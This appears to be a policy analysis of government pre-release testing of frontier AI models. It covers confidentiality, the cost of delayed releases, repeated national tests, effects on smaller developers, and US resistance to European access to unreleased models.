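Developers have good reasons to limit who sees an unreleased model, since a leak could reveal a product plan, a training method or a way to attack someone's computers. The American order addresses this risk with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and any European arrangement would need similar terms. But secrecy can go too far. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish its review framework, which the government could do without revealing anything about a particular model.

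#### Slower releases and repeated tests

A review can be expensive if a company has to wait for it. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and a new model would add 10% to its revenue. Postponing the worldwide release by 30 days then costs:

$50 billion × 0.10 × (30 ÷ 365) ≈ $410 million

If three governments each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, the cost would rise to about $1.2 billion. Testing at the same time would keep it at $410 million, and working alongside the evaluators the company already uses could bring it close to zero. The White House's request to test models before AISI would prevent governments from saving time by testing simultaneously.

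Repeating a test can be useful. A second institute may notice a mistake in the first one's method, or test software that matters mainly in its own country. A common set of basic tests, followed by a few national ones, would avoid most of the duplication.

Large companies can also bear these costs more easily than small ones. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, which The Decoder notes would favour well-funded companies and could shut Chinese open models out of the American market. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has warned against letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the standard. He was criticising Amodei's request to loosen competition rules so developers could cooperate on safety, but the same concern applies if leading companies help write the tests. A high compute threshold would exempt most smaller developers from testing.

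#### Resistance from the United States

American opposition is the hardest of these problems for the EU to solve. The US government can order a developer to withhold a model, and in September it appears to have got one withheld just by asking. The EU can threaten to close its market, but if it did, European users would lose access too, and EU regulators still wouldn't get to see an unreleased model.

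The British case suggests that persuasion can work, since the US government reportedly restored AISI's access within weeks. But the UK was asking for research access and had years of experience to offer. A European request would be easier to grant if it came from a testing team with no role in imposing fines, though the EU would then have to decide what that team could tell the AI Office. Congress could make CAISI's tests mandatory, as OpenAI has proposed, but European authorities would see the results only if American law and the US government allowed CAISI to share them.
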